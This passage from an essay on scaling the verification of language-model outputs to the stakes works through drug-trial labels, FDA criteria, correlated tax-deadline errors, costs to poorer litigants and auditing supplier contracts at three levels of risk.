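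The company then uses the same labels as its only evidence of how often the drug causes fainting, and that rate will determine whether the packaging warns drivers. The stakes are now high, and checking 60 notes is far too few. If 20 of the 2,000 patients fainted, a random 60 would include fewer than one of them on average, so the company would learn almost nothing about how many cases the model missed. At five minutes a note, people could read all 2,000 in about 167 hours, which is little work for a drug trial. The readers should not know who received the drug, so that their mistakes are unrelated to the treatment. The company could also rely less on the model by counting the cases recorded on the standard forms.

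The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models, but its matrix does not specify how strict. Under the reliance rule, they might have to be very strict. Suppose sending a participant home saves £500 of hospital care, and a reaction at home would do harm equivalent to £5 million. The model would then have to be right for at least 99.99% of the people it sent home. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 error-free cases, more than an ordinary trial could supply. The company would do better to reduce the model's influence, for example by giving participants a monitor to wear.

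*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the same two factors and also considers whether someone could detect an error before it does harm. A supplier will probably query a wrong payment date within a month, while a missed renewal option in a lease may go unnoticed for years.

### Objections to scaling by stakes

People who make a claim often cannot know what others will use it for. An economist who uses a language model to label exclusivity clauses in 2026 does not know that a competition authority will cite the results in 2031. Following Jeffrey's solution, the economist can record how often the labels are wrong, keep the materials, and leave the authority to decide how much more checking its decision needs. The economist should still do any work that will be impossible later, such as saving the outputs before the provider withdraws the model. This takes little effort, so little is wasted if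 the stakes turn out to be low.

Claims also move from minor uses to major ones. A purchasing manager's rough total may go into a budget, then into the accounts, and later into a lawsuit. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) warns that when one system's output becomes another's input, an error can pass through interpretation, pricing and action without anyone recognising it. The FDA's context of use partly addresses this, because a model that is credible for one purpose isn't considered credible for another until someone tests it for that purpose. Whoever moves a claim to a higher-stakes use should be responsible for the extra checks.

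This works only if the new user knows where the claim came from. A note reading "extracted by a model, 60 rows checked, for planning only" is easily lost when someone copies the total into a slide. Storing the note beside each amount in the table would help, but nobody has a complete solution.

Many small uses of one model can add up to a large risk. Suppose 10,000 small businesses ask the same model for a tax deadline, and each would lose £300 if the answer were wrong. The chance of an error is 2% and a check costs £40, so under the checking rule, no business should check. If the errors were independent, about 200 businesses would lose a total of £60,000. But if the model gives every business the same answer, there is a 2% chance that they will all lose money, for a total of £3 million.

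The average loss is £60,000 in both cases, but one check could protect all 10,000 businesses if they shared the result. A £40 check that is 90% effective would prevent £54,000 of expected loss. The checking rule therefore survives the objection, but the loss should include everyone who relies on the same answer. No single business has a reason to pay for the others, so the provider, a trade association or the tax authority would have to arrange the check. Auditors likewise add up small errors across a company's accounts.

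Expensive checks can also exclude people with less money. A tenant with a £2,000 claim may rely on a model to translate the landlord's messages, but hiring an expert to validate the translation may cost £3,000. The XRB expects the new draft standards to cost smaller audit practices proportionately more, because they have fewer specialists.

Relaxing the standard for poorer parties would shift the risk of error to their opponents, who may also be poor. Making checks cheaper is fairer. A court could pay for one independent test of a popular translation system and let every litigant cite it. It could also put the burden of checking on the party that controls the system, which would have helped the people whom the Post Office prosecuted with Horizon data. £2,000 is a larger loss to a tenant than to a large landlord, so a rule that measures stakes only in money tends to give poor people too little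 protection.

Rejecting a true claim can also do harm. The reliance rule includes that harm in B, which lowers the required probability. In the FDA's hospital example, the agency considers only the participant wrongly sent home, but keeping everyone in hospital overnight uses beds that other patients may need.

How much a wrongful rejection matters depends on what happens next. The PCAOB treats wrongly rejecting a correct balance as an efficiency problem, because further work will ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. A defendant may not get a second chance. Suppose a defendant offers a model's translation of a message that supports an alibi. By Blackstone's ratio, wrongly rejecting the translation is ten times worse than wrongly believing it, so a jury should give it weight even if it is only 10% likely to be accurate and no other evidence bears on the alibi. If courts required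 every model output to be 99% likely to be accurate because trials are serious, juries would convict innocent people.

### The contracts at three levels of stakes

The manufacturer's purchasing manager uses the model's list of minimum payments to decide which suppliers to call about better terms. The staff will read each contract before they call, so an error in the list wastes a few minutes. Software should confirm that the model processed all 5,000 contracts and that each quoted clause appears in the contract cited for it. Checking a sample of the contracts by hand would take more time than it saves.

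The company prints the $400 million total in the notes to its accounts, where an error of $20 million would matter to investors. Suppose 400 of the contracts account for $320 million. The auditor reads all 400 and confirms the terms of the largest with the suppliers. The auditor then reads a random 60 of the other 4,600. If those 60 contain no errors, at most about 5% of the 4,600 are likely to be wrong. If the wrong ones are of typical size, they involve about $4 million. To look for missing or understated obligations, the auditor compares the table with last year's payments to each supplier. At half an hour a contract, the reading takes 230 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to read every contract.

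In a criminal trial, prosecutors accuse the finance director of hiding $200 million of further commitments, which the model found in 150 contracts. Two lawyers each read all 150 without seeing the model's answers, which takes 150 hours in total. The prosecutors then offer the contracts themselves as evidence, and give the defence the prompts and the output of every run. The jury can read the clauses, so the model has little influence on the verdict. The error most likely to lead to a wrongful conviction is missing an amendment that cancelled one of the minimum payments. That amendment may be in a separate file, so the lawyers also search the other 4,850 contracts and the company's correspondence with those suppliers, and ask each supplier whether the minimum still applied.
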